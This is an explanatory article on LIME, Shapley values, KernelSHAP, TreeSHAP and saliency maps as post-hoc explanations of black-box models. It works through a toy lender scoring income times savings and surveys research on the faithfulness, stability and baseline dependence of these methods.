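# LIME, Shapley values and saliency maps: how they explain black-box models, and how they are used in practice

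## What a post-hoc explanation is

LIME, Shapley values and saliency maps are methods for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models that are too complex to understand directly. Each takes a trained model and a single prediction and returns a list of numbers that divides the prediction among the model's inputs, such as an applicant's income and debts or the pixels in a photograph. People apply these methods to credit scores, medical diagnoses and image classifiers. The numbers are easier to produce than to interpret correctly, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces many of the known failures to mathematical choices that vary between methods and that users rarely see.

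The three families appeared within about four years. Karen Simonyan and colleagues introduced gradient saliency for image classifiers in 2013. It measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which runs the model on many altered copies of one case and fits a simple model to the results. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which divides a prediction among inputs using a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players.

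### Models and black boxes

A predictive model is a function f that takes a list of feature values x, such as income, age or the brightness of a pixel, and returns a number f(x), such as the probability that a borrower defaults. If the model has few features and only adds up points for each, anyone can work out by hand why an applicant scored 620 and not 640. Lundberg and Lee remark that the best explanation of such a model is the model itself.

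Boosted trees and neural networks can't be read this way. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions ("is income above 40,000?") that ends in a number, and a small tree is easy to read. Boosting fits hundreds or thousands of trees in sequence, each one to the errors left by those before it, and adds up their outputs. Each tree is still readable on its own, but the same feature appears in many trees, combined with different features each time, and nobody can hold the whole sum in mind. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums and applies a non-linear function at each layer. In *Managing explanations*, a paper for financial supervisors, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) attribute the difficulty to the number of parameters (often more than there are data points) and the amount of non-linear computation.

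Secrecy can make a black box too. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, counts as black boxes both functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and functions that a company keeps to itself. Her example of the latter is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions and that takes more than 130 factors as input. The two cases call for different remedies. Disclosure would open a secret scorecard, but publishing every weight of a large neural network would leave most readers where they started. (Rudin's own remedy is to build interpretable models instead.)

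### The vocabulary

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate procedure produces after training, without changing the model. For example, after a bank's model rejects a loan application, a second program might list the size of the loan and the applicant's income as the main factors. Researchers agree on little beyond this basic definition. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to survey 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. They found a formal definition of what the explanation was meant to achieve in only 11% of the papers, while 77% proposed a new method.

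An attribution is a post-hoc explanation that gives each feature one number. The number's sign shows whether the feature counts for or against the prediction, and its size shows how much. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts flu, where sneezing and headache count for the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it. In SHAP and several other methods, a starting value plus all the features' numbers equals the model's output exactly.

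That starting value comes from the baseline, the reference input or group of inputs with which the method compares the case. Each contribution is measured relative to this baseline, so it can change when the baseline does. An income of 50,000 may count in an applicant's favour when the comparison group is the whole country and against her when it is a private bank's clients. None of the usual baselines is neutral. Sarpong and Commey list a vector of zeros, the population average, a sample of the training data and, for a photograph, a blurred copy of it.

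A local explanation, such as "your debts lowered your score", concerns one prediction. A global explanation, such as "debt is the strongest factor across our customers", concerns the model's behaviour over many predictions. Neither implies the other because, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, a feature that matters greatly overall may be irrelevant to a particular case, and vice versa.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model does, not how convincing it looks. Rudin again uses COMPAS as a cautionary example. ProPublica, a news organisation, fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, with race among its inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, and COMPAS appears to be non-linear, so a linear model could use race to reproduce scores that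 COMPAS computes without it. Matching a model's outputs is therefore weak evidence of having found its inputs, and human approval is even weaker evidence. In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) distinguish explanations, which give the actual reasons for a decision, from justifications, which give good reasons for it. They complain that researchers often present heat maps that highlight where a person would look as if this showed that the explanation was faithful.

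Researchers disagree about how faithful a post-hoc explanation must be. Rudin argues that it must be wrong somewhere, since a perfectly faithful explanation would simply be the model, and that a user who knows explanations are right 90% of the time still cannot tell whether a particular one is right. Freiesleben and König answer that any simple account of a complicated function leaves things out, and that a method does nothing wrong in describing only one aspect of it. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) develops the similar idea that an attribution is a statistic of a function, much as an average is a statistic of a data set, and omitting the spread does not make an average unfaithful. But people need to know which question an average answers, and Bordt and colleagues think that most attribution methods fail to make this clear.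 The two sides are closer than their tone suggests, since Rudin herself proposes renaming many such explanations "summaries of predictions".

Stability is the degree to which an explanation stays the same when the case, the random seed or the training run changes slightly. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) defines one form of it precisely. Given a region around a case and a tolerance for each feature, the SHAP values are locally stable if, for every other case in the region, each feature's SHAP value is within its tolerance of the original. In the paper's example, a heart-disease model gives a 43-year-old patient an attribution of −0.22 for age. Most other patients of about 43 get between −0.3 and −0.1, which is reasonably stable. For another patient, the 50 nearest neighbours, some of almost the same age,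 have age attributions on both sides of zero, so one patient's attribution is no guide to another's. This kind of stability requires the model itself to be stable, because SHAP values add up to the output. If each value can move only within its tolerance, the output can move by no more than the sum of the tolerances.

### Three questions that users confuse

Someone who asks why a model rejected a loan application may want to know what the model computed, what is true in the world, or what would change the outcome. An attribution describes only what the model computed, relative to some baseline, but users routinely take it as an answer to the other two questions.

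An attribution describes how a model uses its inputs, but people can mistake it for a claim about the world. *cc-Shapley* (2026) contains a small example about diabetes in which a carbohydrate-rich breakfast receives a negative attribution, meaning that more carbohydrates lower the predicted probability of disease. The data include a third measurement, such as blood sugar, that both the disease and the breakfast influence. A high reading after a heavy meal is weaker evidence of diabetes than the same reading without one, so the model is right to correct for the breakfast, and the attribution accurately reflects this. It would be a mistake to conclude that the breakfast is good for health. According to Sarpong and Commey, attributions support causal conclusions only under assumptions about how the data arose, and these assumptions are seldom stated and even less often true.

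Whether an explanation is meant to describe the model or the world can decide which calculation to run. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two versions of Shapley values. The marginal version fills in unknown features from the whole population, and the conditional version fills them in only from cases that share the known features. The first test used a loan-default model trained on data from the lending site LendingClub. When each applicant's highest-ranked features were reset to the average, one at a time, the predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking, which gives credit only to features that the model uses. The second test used gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking recovered more of the true genes because it spreads credit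 over correlated genes, including some that the fitted model did not use. The marginal version was therefore better for a loan applicant asking about the model, and the conditional version for a biologist asking about the disease. Because the drug response was simulated, the gene result demonstrates the principle but does not measure how often it matters in practice.

What would change the outcome is a further matter, and here attributions can mislead even about the model. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, construct a system with three yes-or-no features A₁, A₂ and A₃, all of them present (equal to 1), that decides "yes" whenever the score reaches 1:

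score = A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃ = 22

The Shapley values are 6, 6 and 10, so A₃ looks the most important. Yet removing A₃ only lowers the score to 2, which is still a "yes", and changing A₃ alone never alters the decision, whatever the values of the other two features. Attributing the decision instead of the score corrects this, giving weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, but a system whose score is just A₁ × A₂ gets the same weights. In the original system, the decision changes only if both A₁ and A₂ are removed, whereas in the second, removing either is enough. A person hoping to reverse a decision would want to know which system made it.

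Even the sign of an attribution can be a poor guide to action. In an example from *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025), the score is x₁ − x₂² and the person being scored has x₂ = 4. With independent features, the Shapley value of x₂ is the population average of x₂² minus 16. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the population, that average is 13 and the attribution is −3. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the attribution is +12. The sign changes with the population, even though a small increase in x₂ would lower this person's score in both cases.

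A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the output. However, other inputs may also change while a person acts on it. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old with a $4,000 balance whose bank tells her that she would have got the loan with $14,000. She saves $5,000 a year and reapplies at 34. Whether $14,000 is still enough depends on how the model treats people two years older, which the explanation did not cover.

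### Who wants an explanation

Developers use attributions to find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical data set in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. Accuracy figures would hide this problem, but an attribution would reveal it by listing the ID number as a leading factor. Validators, who test a model independently of its builders, care mostly about its general behaviour, as do regulators. Decision-makers such as doctors and loan officers must decide whether to rely on the output in a single case. The people affected want to understand a decision about themselves so that they can contest it or do better next time, and in some places the law entitles them to an explanation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues therefore match global explanations to developers, validators and regulators, and local ones to individual customers.

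These needs can conflict even within one person. Freiesleben and König give the example of age. An applicant who wants advice on getting the loan can't make herself younger, so a helpful explanation leaves age out, but if she suspects discrimination, the explanation needs to include it.

### A toy lender

The methods are easiest to compare on a model that hides nothing. Suppose a lender scores applicants by multiplying income by savings, each in units that give it a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 among all applicants:

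score = income × savings

One applicant has an income of 2 and savings of 3, so her score is 6. Someone with average income and savings would score 1.

The example deliberately multiplies income by savings so that the effect of one depends on the other. An applicant with no savings scores zero however much she earns. If the lender added the two features instead, each one's contribution would depend on that feature alone, and Günther and colleagues note that SHAP values behave as users expect for additive models of this sort. Large boosted trees and neural networks contain many interactions, which is one reason to study a single one where it is easy to see.

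The model multiplied 2 by 3. The formula doesn't show whether people with high scores repay their loans, because that is a fact about borrowers. We also can't say what would change the outcome until the lender sets a cut-off. Attribution methods are meant to answer another question, whether her income or her savings mattered more. This is harder than the arithmetic, because her savings are further above average than her income is, but her income is the number that gets multiplied by 3.

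## LIME: a simple model fitted around one prediction

The toy lender's formula is curved, but over a small enough region a flat surface fits almost any smooth formula well, and the surface's slopes are easy to read. LIME fits such a surface, called a linear surrogate model, around the case being explained and reports the slopes as the attribution. The hard part is choosing how small the region should be and which points in it to test.

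### The algorithm

The procedure of Ribeiro and colleagues requires no access to the model's inner workings, only the ability to run it.

1. Make altered copies of the case, usually thousands of them, by changing or removing some of its features at random.
2. Run the black-box model on every copy and record the outputs.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original case.
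4. Fit a linear model to the outputs, counting heavier copies for more and allowing only a few features.
5. Report the coefficients of the linear model.

In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over the copies z, f(z) is the black-box output and π(z) is the weight. The surrogate works from z′, a simplified description of the copy as a list of ones and zeros that records which parts of the original case it keeps. The last term, Ω(g), penalises complexity. For linear surrogates, Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for up to K features and to infinity beyond that, so it acts as a hard limit. Searching every combination of K features would take too long. They instead choose the K features with the lasso, a regression that pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero, and then refit those features by weighted least squares. (KernelSHAP,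 a way of estimating Shapley values, solves a very similar regression with different weights.)

The weight comes from a Gaussian kernel, π = exp(−D²/2ν²), where D is the distance from the case and ν is the kernel width. A copy one width away gets a weight of 0.61, and a copy three widths away gets 0.01. The original paper leaves out the 2, so its widths differ from the software's by a factor of √2. According to the LIME software's documentation, the default width for tabular data is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, or 1.06 for two features and 3.35 for twenty. Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025), in *Green LIME*, suggest that this value probably worked best in the developers' experiments and find no deeper reason for it.

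Most of the computing time goes into running the black-box model. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered copies of the input to explain one prediction of a 1,000-tree forest in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

### Bins, words and image regions

People may struggle to read an explanation in terms of the model's own inputs, so LIME usually uses simpler features. For tables, the software by default divides each numerical feature into quartiles, and the surrogate's inputs record only whether a copy falls in the same quartile as the case. The explanation then lists conditions such as "income in the top quarter", each with a coefficient. To make a copy, the software picks a quartile at random for each feature separately, then a value inside it. The copies therefore come from the whole range of the data rather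 than the neighbourhood of the case, and because they ignore correlations between features, a copy may well describe a 20-year-old with thirty years of employment.

For text, the simplified features are words, and each copy is the document with some words removed. Ribeiro and colleagues used this version on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The words with the largest coefficients for one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier relied on words from message headers, a flaw that could not be detected from its accuracy alone.

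For images, an algorithm divides the picture into super-pixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and LIME greys out some of them in each copy. The choice of simplified features limits what the explanation can express. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No set of patches can explain that prediction, because the tone covers the whole picture.

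### The toy lender

The same applicant has an income of 2 and savings of 3. Suppose income and savings are independent and normally distributed, and the lender switches off the quartile bins and draws a very large number of copies from the applicant population, where both features average 1.

Multiplying a normal population by Gaussian weights gives another normal distribution, whose centre lies between the population average and the applicant. By a formula in Garreau and von Luxburg's *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), with each feature in units of its standard deviation, the centre is

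(ν² × average + case) / (ν² + 1)

At width 1, the weighted average of the copies is exactly halfway, at an income of 1.5 and savings of 2. When a least-squares fit approximates a product of two independent features, each feature's slope is the weighted average of the other feature. The coefficients are therefore 2 for income and 1.5 for savings.

| Kernel width | Income | Savings | Surrogate's score for her (true score: 6) |
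|---|---|---|---|
| Very narrow | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Very wide | 1 | 1 | 4 |

With a very narrow kernel, the coefficients describe this applicant. One more unit of income would add 3 to her score, because her savings are 3. If the kernel is very wide, they are the slopes of an ordinary regression over the whole population, and every other applicant would get the same coefficients. At width 1, they describe a hypothetical person halfway between her and the average. All three pairs look equally "local" on the screen, so a reader can't tell which one applies without knowing the width.

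With two features, the default width is 1.06, and LIME gives coefficients of about 1.94 for income and 1.47 for savings. Adding eighteen columns that the model ignores to the lender's data raises the default width to 3.35. LIME correctly gives the new columns coefficients of zero, but the greater width lowers the coefficients on income and savings to 1.16 and 1.08. The explanation is now close to the population regression, even though the model and the applicant have not changed.

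The software can also centre the copies on the applicant instead of the population average. The coefficients are then 3 and 2 at every width, because the formula is a simple product. With a more irregular formula, the width would matter again.

Which feature mattered more also depends on how the user reads the output. Stadler and colleagues multiply each coefficient by the case's standardised value, to get a contribution instead of a slope. Her income is one standard deviation above average and her savings are two, so at width 1 income contributes 2 and savings contribute 3, even though income has the steeper slope.

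With the default quartile bins, LIME gives income and savings equal coefficients, apart from sampling noise, because an income of 2 and savings of 3 both fall in the top quarter of applicants and the model treats the two features symmetrically. An applicant with an income of 3 and savings of 2 would get the same explanation.

### What LIME recovers, and what it can lose

LIME's answers can be checked on models that are already simple. Garreau and von Luxburg worked out the coefficients that a slightly simplified version of tabular LIME gives for linear models, and the results were partly reassuring. Given enough perturbed copies of the input, each coefficient settles at a value proportional to the model's slope for that feature, and features the model never uses get zero.

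However, the constant of proportionality differs between features. In one of their experiments, the model was 10x₁ − 10x₂, and eight other features had no effect on its output. At width 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 for x₁ and −4.1 for x₂, although the two features have equally steep slopes. At width 0.53, the coefficient for x₂ became zero, while the one for x₁ did not.

The bins cause this. For a linear model, the coefficient equals the model's slope multiplied by the difference between two weighted averages of the feature, one over the copies inside the case's bin and one over the copies outside it. If the two averages are equal, the coefficient is zero and the feature drops out of the explanation, no matter how steep the slope is. Changing the width shifts both averages and can make them equal.

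Garreau and von Luxburg's *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) extends the analysis to the default software, which weights each copy by the number of features whose bins differ from those of the case, rather than by the actual distance. As a result, the width has no effect on the coefficients of a linear model, but the number of bins does. In an experiment with evenly spread data and a case near the middle of every feature, four bins gave sizeable coefficients. Five bins put all of them near zero, because the case was then in the central bin, and the average inside that bin equals the average outside it. An explanation for an applicant with a middling income could therefore leave out income only because someone chose five bins instead of four.

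For non-linear models, the width matters in the default software too. In a model of wine quality, one feature's coefficient was negative at some widths and positive at others. Counting bins also gives features credit they don't deserve. If a model is flat except for a bump in one corner, a case far from the bump can still get a large coefficient for a feature on which the two share a bin. Garreau and von Luxburg expect this to matter less when there are many features, because such overlaps are rarer.

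The theory for other kinds of data is less complete. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives LIME's coefficients when it perturbs a text by removing words, and finds them meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that, for smooth models, the coefficient of an image region is close to the sum of the scores that integrated gradients, a saliency method, gives the region's pixels.

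Researchers disagree about the default width. Garreau and von Luxburg consider it satisfactory and advise large values, because the coefficients shrink to zero and behave erratically when the width is small. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, object that a width above 1 isn't truly local, and the default exceeds 1 with only two features. The toy lender example supports both views, because a wide kernel gives well-behaved coefficients that mostly describe people other than the one whose prediction is being explained.

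### Repeated runs

Because the copies are random, two runs on the same case can produce different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues called the method "fairly robust to sampling noise", reasoning that distant copies carry little weight. *S-LIME* (2021), however, reports an experiment in which a forest of 500 trees classified breast-cancer data and LIME explained one randomly chosen case 100 times. Only three features appeared consistently in the explanations, and their order changed from run to run. Stadler and colleagues warn that, with few copies and a narrow kernel, a feature can count in favour of a prediction in one run and against it in the next.

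More copies make the explanation more consistent, and Garreau and von Luxburg's theorem guarantees that the coefficients converge, though not that they converge quickly. When the width is below 1 and there are more than about ten features, the theorem requires an impractical number of copies. A kernel narrow enough to be local gives most copies almost no weight, so the fit depends on the few that happen to land nearby. The easiest way to speed up an explanation is to run the model on fewer copies, but *BayLIME* (2020) points out that this makes the inconsistency worse. The quartile bins add a little more noise, because the software must turn each bin back into a specific value at random, as *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) notes.

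A user can at least detect this kind of instability by running LIME several times. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) does this and counts how often each feature is selected, then repeats the test with other sample sizes and widths. Varying these settings matters because an explanation that is the same on every run may still depend on them.

### The choice of image regions

For images, the division into regions is one of those settings. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, tested it on scanned pages, using a neural network that sorts documents into types such as invoices, budgets and forms. They kept the network fixed and varied only how LIME divided the page. They compared Quickshift and SLIC, two standard super-pixel algorithms that group similar pixels, with a plain grid and with boxes that text-recognition software had drawn around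 the writing.

| Regions | Agreement between runs | Fit of surrogate (R²) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |

Agreement is the average rank correlation between the region scores of repeated runs. The insertion score measures how fast the network's confidence rises when the regions rated most important are added first, and the deletion score measures how fast it falls when they are removed first.

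Part of the gain in agreement comes from having fewer regions to rank. When Telnoff and colleagues combined the text boxes with finer grids, agreement fell from 0.84 with a 4 × 4 grid to 0.62 with a 30 × 10 grid. The 4 × 4 grid without text boxes was the most repeatable, but it did worse than the text boxes on insertion and deletion, so repeatability alone is a poor reason to choose it.

Explanations built on text boxes also revealed a fault in the network. Many pages in the data set carry identification codes, and the network used these codes as a shortcut for predicting the document type. Explanations built on super-pixels often obscured the shortcut, so an auditor using the standard settings could have missed it.

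LIME's explanation also depends on what replaces a hidden region. *GLIME* (2023) compares LIME explanations that use different reference values for removed features. It measures the overlap between their lists of top features as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average overlap stayed below 0.7 even with more than 2,000 altered copies of the input.

### Repairs

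More than 21,000 papers had cited LIME by January 2025, and many of them propose a fix. In their survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), Knab, Marton and colleagues group the complaints about LIME under locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability and efficiency. They warn that these interact, since making an explanation more local can make it slower, and using more computation can make it more stable.

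The simplest way to get the same explanation every time is to fix the random seed, but this only hides the instability, since a different seed might still give a different explanation. A variant called DLIME replaces the random copies with real training cases similar to the one being explained. This makes the result deterministic, although *OptiLIME* (2020) cautions that the approximation may be poor where training cases are scarce. S-LIME keeps the random copies and adds more until the selected features stop changing. The user does not have to guess how many copies are needed, but the method may need many more runs of the model. BayLIME combines the copies with prior knowledge, supplied by the user, about which features matter. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) lists the risk that wrong priors will bias the explanation.

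These fixes address noise, but the toy lender's results had none. Even with unlimited copies, her coefficients were (3, 2), (2, 1.5) or (1, 1), depending on the width. OptiLIME searches for a width that balances stability against closeness of fit. The search needs many repeated runs, and the user must still decide how much stability to give up for a closer fit.

Other variants, such as GLIME and LEMON, draw the copies near the case from the start, instead of drawing them from everywhere and giving most of them almost no weight. To measure how much this helps, Shrestha and colleagues compared LIME, LEMON and their own HF-LIME, which draws copies as LEMON does but fits a more flexible surrogate made of connected straight pieces. Across five data sets and three types of model, LEMON's error was on average 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 65% lower. Most of the improvement therefore came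 from sampling near the case and not from the more flexible surrogate. The test points came from the same local distribution on which LEMON and HF-LIME train, which favours both methods. Even so, some of LIME's errors were large. For a neural network on wine data at the default width, its typical error on a predicted probability was 0.50, while always predicting 50% would give an error of at most 0.50.

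Stadler and colleagues instead get comparable results with far fewer runs of the model. They choose which copies to run through it using the statistical theory of experimental design, which picks the measurements that reveal most about the quantities of interest. The user must still set the width, which they consider difficult, if not impossible, to do sensibly when nobody knows the shape of the model. A model may also be nearly flat around one applicant and sharply curved around another, so a width that suits the first may not suit the second.

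LIME can make errors even when its coefficients are computed exactly. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, consider models that use different features in different regions of the input space. For example, a lender might score homeowners on income alone and renters on savings alone. Savings don't affect a homeowner's score, but LIME's altered copies of the homeowner include renters, so savings receive a nonzero coefficient unless the kernel is narrow enough to exclude the renters. This doesn't contradict Garreau and von Luxburg, whose guarantee covers only features that the model never uses. Amoukou and Brunel propose grouping cases in which the same features matter and giving each case its group's attribution. The user must then choose how to form the groups and accept the same explanation for everyone in a group.

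Some methods, such as HF-LIME, replace the flat surrogate with a more flexible one. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use a neural decision tree, a small tree whose yes-or-no splits are softened so that training can adjust them all together. They found that it matched black-box models more closely than the usual surrogates on several tabular data sets, but required more computing. A closer fit doesn't always give a simpler explanation. A surrogate for the toy lender that included the term income × savings would reproduce every score at any width, but it would just be the lender's own formula. The applicant would still need a rule for dividing the product between her income and her savings.

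## Shapley values: dividing a prediction among features

LIME describes the toy lender's formula with slopes, whereas Shapley values divide the applicant's score between her income and savings, which produced it together. The method uses a rule that was originally for dividing an amount among people.

### Sharing a group's earnings

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how a group should divide what its members earn together, given what every smaller group could have earned on its own. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, uses gloves to illustrate the problem. Each player owns one glove, a matching pair sells for $1, and an unmatched glove is worthless. Suppose Ann has a left glove, and Bob and Carol each have a right glove. Together they can earn $1. Every matching pair needs Ann's glove, but she earns nothing alone.

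Under Shapley's rule, the players enter a room one at a time in random order, and each receives whatever their arrival adds to the group's earnings. A player's share is the average of these amounts over all possible orders. Ann adds $1 whenever someone arrives before her, which happens in four of the six orders, so her share is 67 cents. Bob adds $1 in only one of the six orders (Ann, Bob, Carol), so he gets 17 cents, as does Carol.

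Written as a formula for d players, with v(S) for the earnings of a group S, player i's share is

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out player i, and |S| is the size of the group. The second bracket is what i adds by joining S. The first is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i: they can line up in |S|! ways, the players after i in (d − |S| − 1)! ways, and there are d! orders in all. For Ann, the weights are 1/3 for an empty room, 1/6 for Bob alone, 1/6 for Carol alone and 1/3 for both. She adds nothing to the empty room and $1 to the other groups, which again gives 2/3.

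Shapley derived the rule from four requirements, or axioms, which Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, lists as follows.

- Efficiency: the shares add up to what the whole group earns.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the same players take part in two games, their shares in the combined game are the sums of their shares in each.

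Only one rule satisfies all four axioms. Serrano finds this surprising, because nothing in them, except perhaps the dummy axiom, hints at averaging what each player adds. He also regards additivity as more of a mathematical convenience than a principle of fairness. But in 1985, the economist Peyton Young derived the same rule without additivity. He replaced it and the dummy axiom with the requirement that a player's share depend only on what that player adds to each group.

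The shares can differ greatly from any obvious measure of size. In one of Serrano's examples, a parliament of 100 seats has two parties with 48 seats each and four with one seat each, and a bill needs 51 votes. The large parties get 0.3 each and the small ones 0.1 each, because the large parties compete for the small parties' votes.

### From a prediction to a game

To apply the rule to a model, we treat the features as the players and the prediction as their joint earnings. It is hard to say what some of the features would have earned without the rest, since most models can't run with a feature such as income left blank. A value function, v(S), defines the model's output when only the features in S are known.

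The simplest rule keeps the applicant's values for the features in S and takes the others from a single baseline case. Sarpong and Commey call this the single-reference value. The marginal and conditional versions instead average the output over many values of the features outside S. Some methods that predate SHAP retrained the model on every subset of the features.

For the toy lender, whose applicant has an income of 2 and savings of 3, the single-reference rule gives these outputs:

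| Known features | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Income only | 2 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Savings only | 0 × 3 = 0 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Both | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 3 = 6 |

With a baseline of (0, 0), the feature added first contributes nothing and the feature added second contributes all 6 points. Each feature is second in half the orders, so income and savings each have a Shapley value of 3. These values sum to 6, the score minus the baseline score of 0.

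With the average applicant (1, 1) as the baseline, income raises the score by 1 if it is added first (from 1 to 2) and by 3 if it is added second (from 3 to 6), so its Shapley value is the average, 2. Savings raise the score by 2 if added first and 4 if added second, so their Shapley value is 3. The two values sum to 5, the difference between this applicant's score of 6 and the average applicant's score of 1. Averaging over the whole population instead gives the same values here, because income and savings are independent and the formula is linear in each.

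The zero baseline would give every applicant an even split, including one with an income of 1 and savings of 6, so it can't show which feature mattered more. Both pairs of numbers still satisfy all of Shapley's axioms, because the axioms determine a single answer only after someone has chosen the value function.

The second result also includes an interaction, which the rule splits evenly between the two features. Starting from the average applicant, raising income alone adds 1 point and raising savings alone adds 2. The other 2 points appear only when both are high, so each feature gets 1 of them. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, propose reporting interactions separately, in a matrix of SHAP interaction values. For this applicant, the matrix would have the separate effects, 1 and 2, on its diagonal and half of the shared 2 points in each of the other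 two cells.

LIME produced the same contributions, 2 and 3, at a kernel width of 1. For a product of two features, a feature's Shapley value is the slope halfway between the baseline and the case, multiplied by the distance between them, and a width of 1 happens to centre LIME's copies at that halfway point. At other widths the two methods disagree. Even at width 1, LIME's surrogate rises from 0.5 for the average applicant to 5.5 for this one, while the Shapley values account for the model's actual rise from 1 to 6.

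Lundberg and Lee restated the axioms for models. Their "local accuracy" is the same as efficiency, and "missingness" gives zero to any feature absent from the input. The most useful property, "consistency", means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, no matter which other features are present, its attribution must not fall. They proved that, for a given way of representing missing features, Shapley values are the only additive attributions with all three properties.

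### KernelSHAP

The formula uses v(S) for every subset of the features, and d features have 2ᵈ subsets. Ten features give 1,024 subsets, which is manageable, but thirty give more than a billion. Each v(S) may be an average over, say, 100 background cases, which multiplies the number of model runs by 100.

One shortcut is to sample a few hundred feature orders at random and average what each feature adds. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that this works well for small or nearly linear models, but that for a decision tree, a regression gives much more accurate estimates from the same number of model runs. That regression became KernelSHAP, which works in four steps.

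1. Draw a sample of subsets of the features.
2. For each subset S, keep the case's own values for the features in S, fill in the rest from the background data, run the model and average the outputs to get v(S).
3. Fit a linear model that predicts v(S) by adding up one coefficient for each feature in S, and weight each subset by the kernel below.
4. Report the coefficients as the Shapley values.

The kernel is

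π(S) = (d − 1) / ( C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) )

where C(d, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. With ten features, a subset of one feature or of nine gets a weight of 0.1, and a subset of five gets about 0.0014, seventy times less. Very small subsets are informative because they show what a feature does almost alone, and very large ones because they show what the model loses without it. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty subset and the full one. In practice, the software turns these into constraints: the fit must start at the baseline output and end exactly at the prediction.

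The toy lender example shows why this works. With the average applicant as the baseline, fitting the two one-feature subsets exactly would give coefficients of 1 for income and 2 for savings, but the coefficients must add up to 5. The two subsets have equal weights, so the best fit adds 1 to each coefficient, giving 2 for income and 3 for savings.

The regression resembles LIME's, but Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's developers chose their kernel by rule of thumb, and that LIME's coefficients therefore don't generally equal the Shapley values. KernelSHAP has no kernel width to choose, but the user must still choose the background data and how many subsets to draw.

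Calculating Shapley values for a linear model requires no sampling. When the features are independent, each feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the feature's value minus its average. If the lender added income and savings instead of multiplying them, the applicant's Shapley values would be 1 and 2.

### TreeSHAP

The structure of boosted trees and random forests makes exact Shapley values practical to compute. A leaf at the end of a path with four splits depends on at most four features, however many the data set contains, so subsets that differ only in other features are interchangeable for that leaf. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced TreeSHAP, which moves down each tree and tracks what proportion of all subsets would reach each branch, grouped by subset size, instead of listing the subsets one by one. Because of additivity,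 the values for a forest are the sums of the values for its trees.

The running time for one case is proportional to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree and D the greatest depth. One model in *Explainable AI for Trees* uses 6,765 trees of depth 4 to predict mortality from 79 features. The formula gives about 1.7 million steps for each person, while 79 features have about 6 × 10²³ subsets. For a kidney-disease data set with 10,745 patient visits, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling methods would need almost two days of processor time for low-noise values and more than three years for interaction values.

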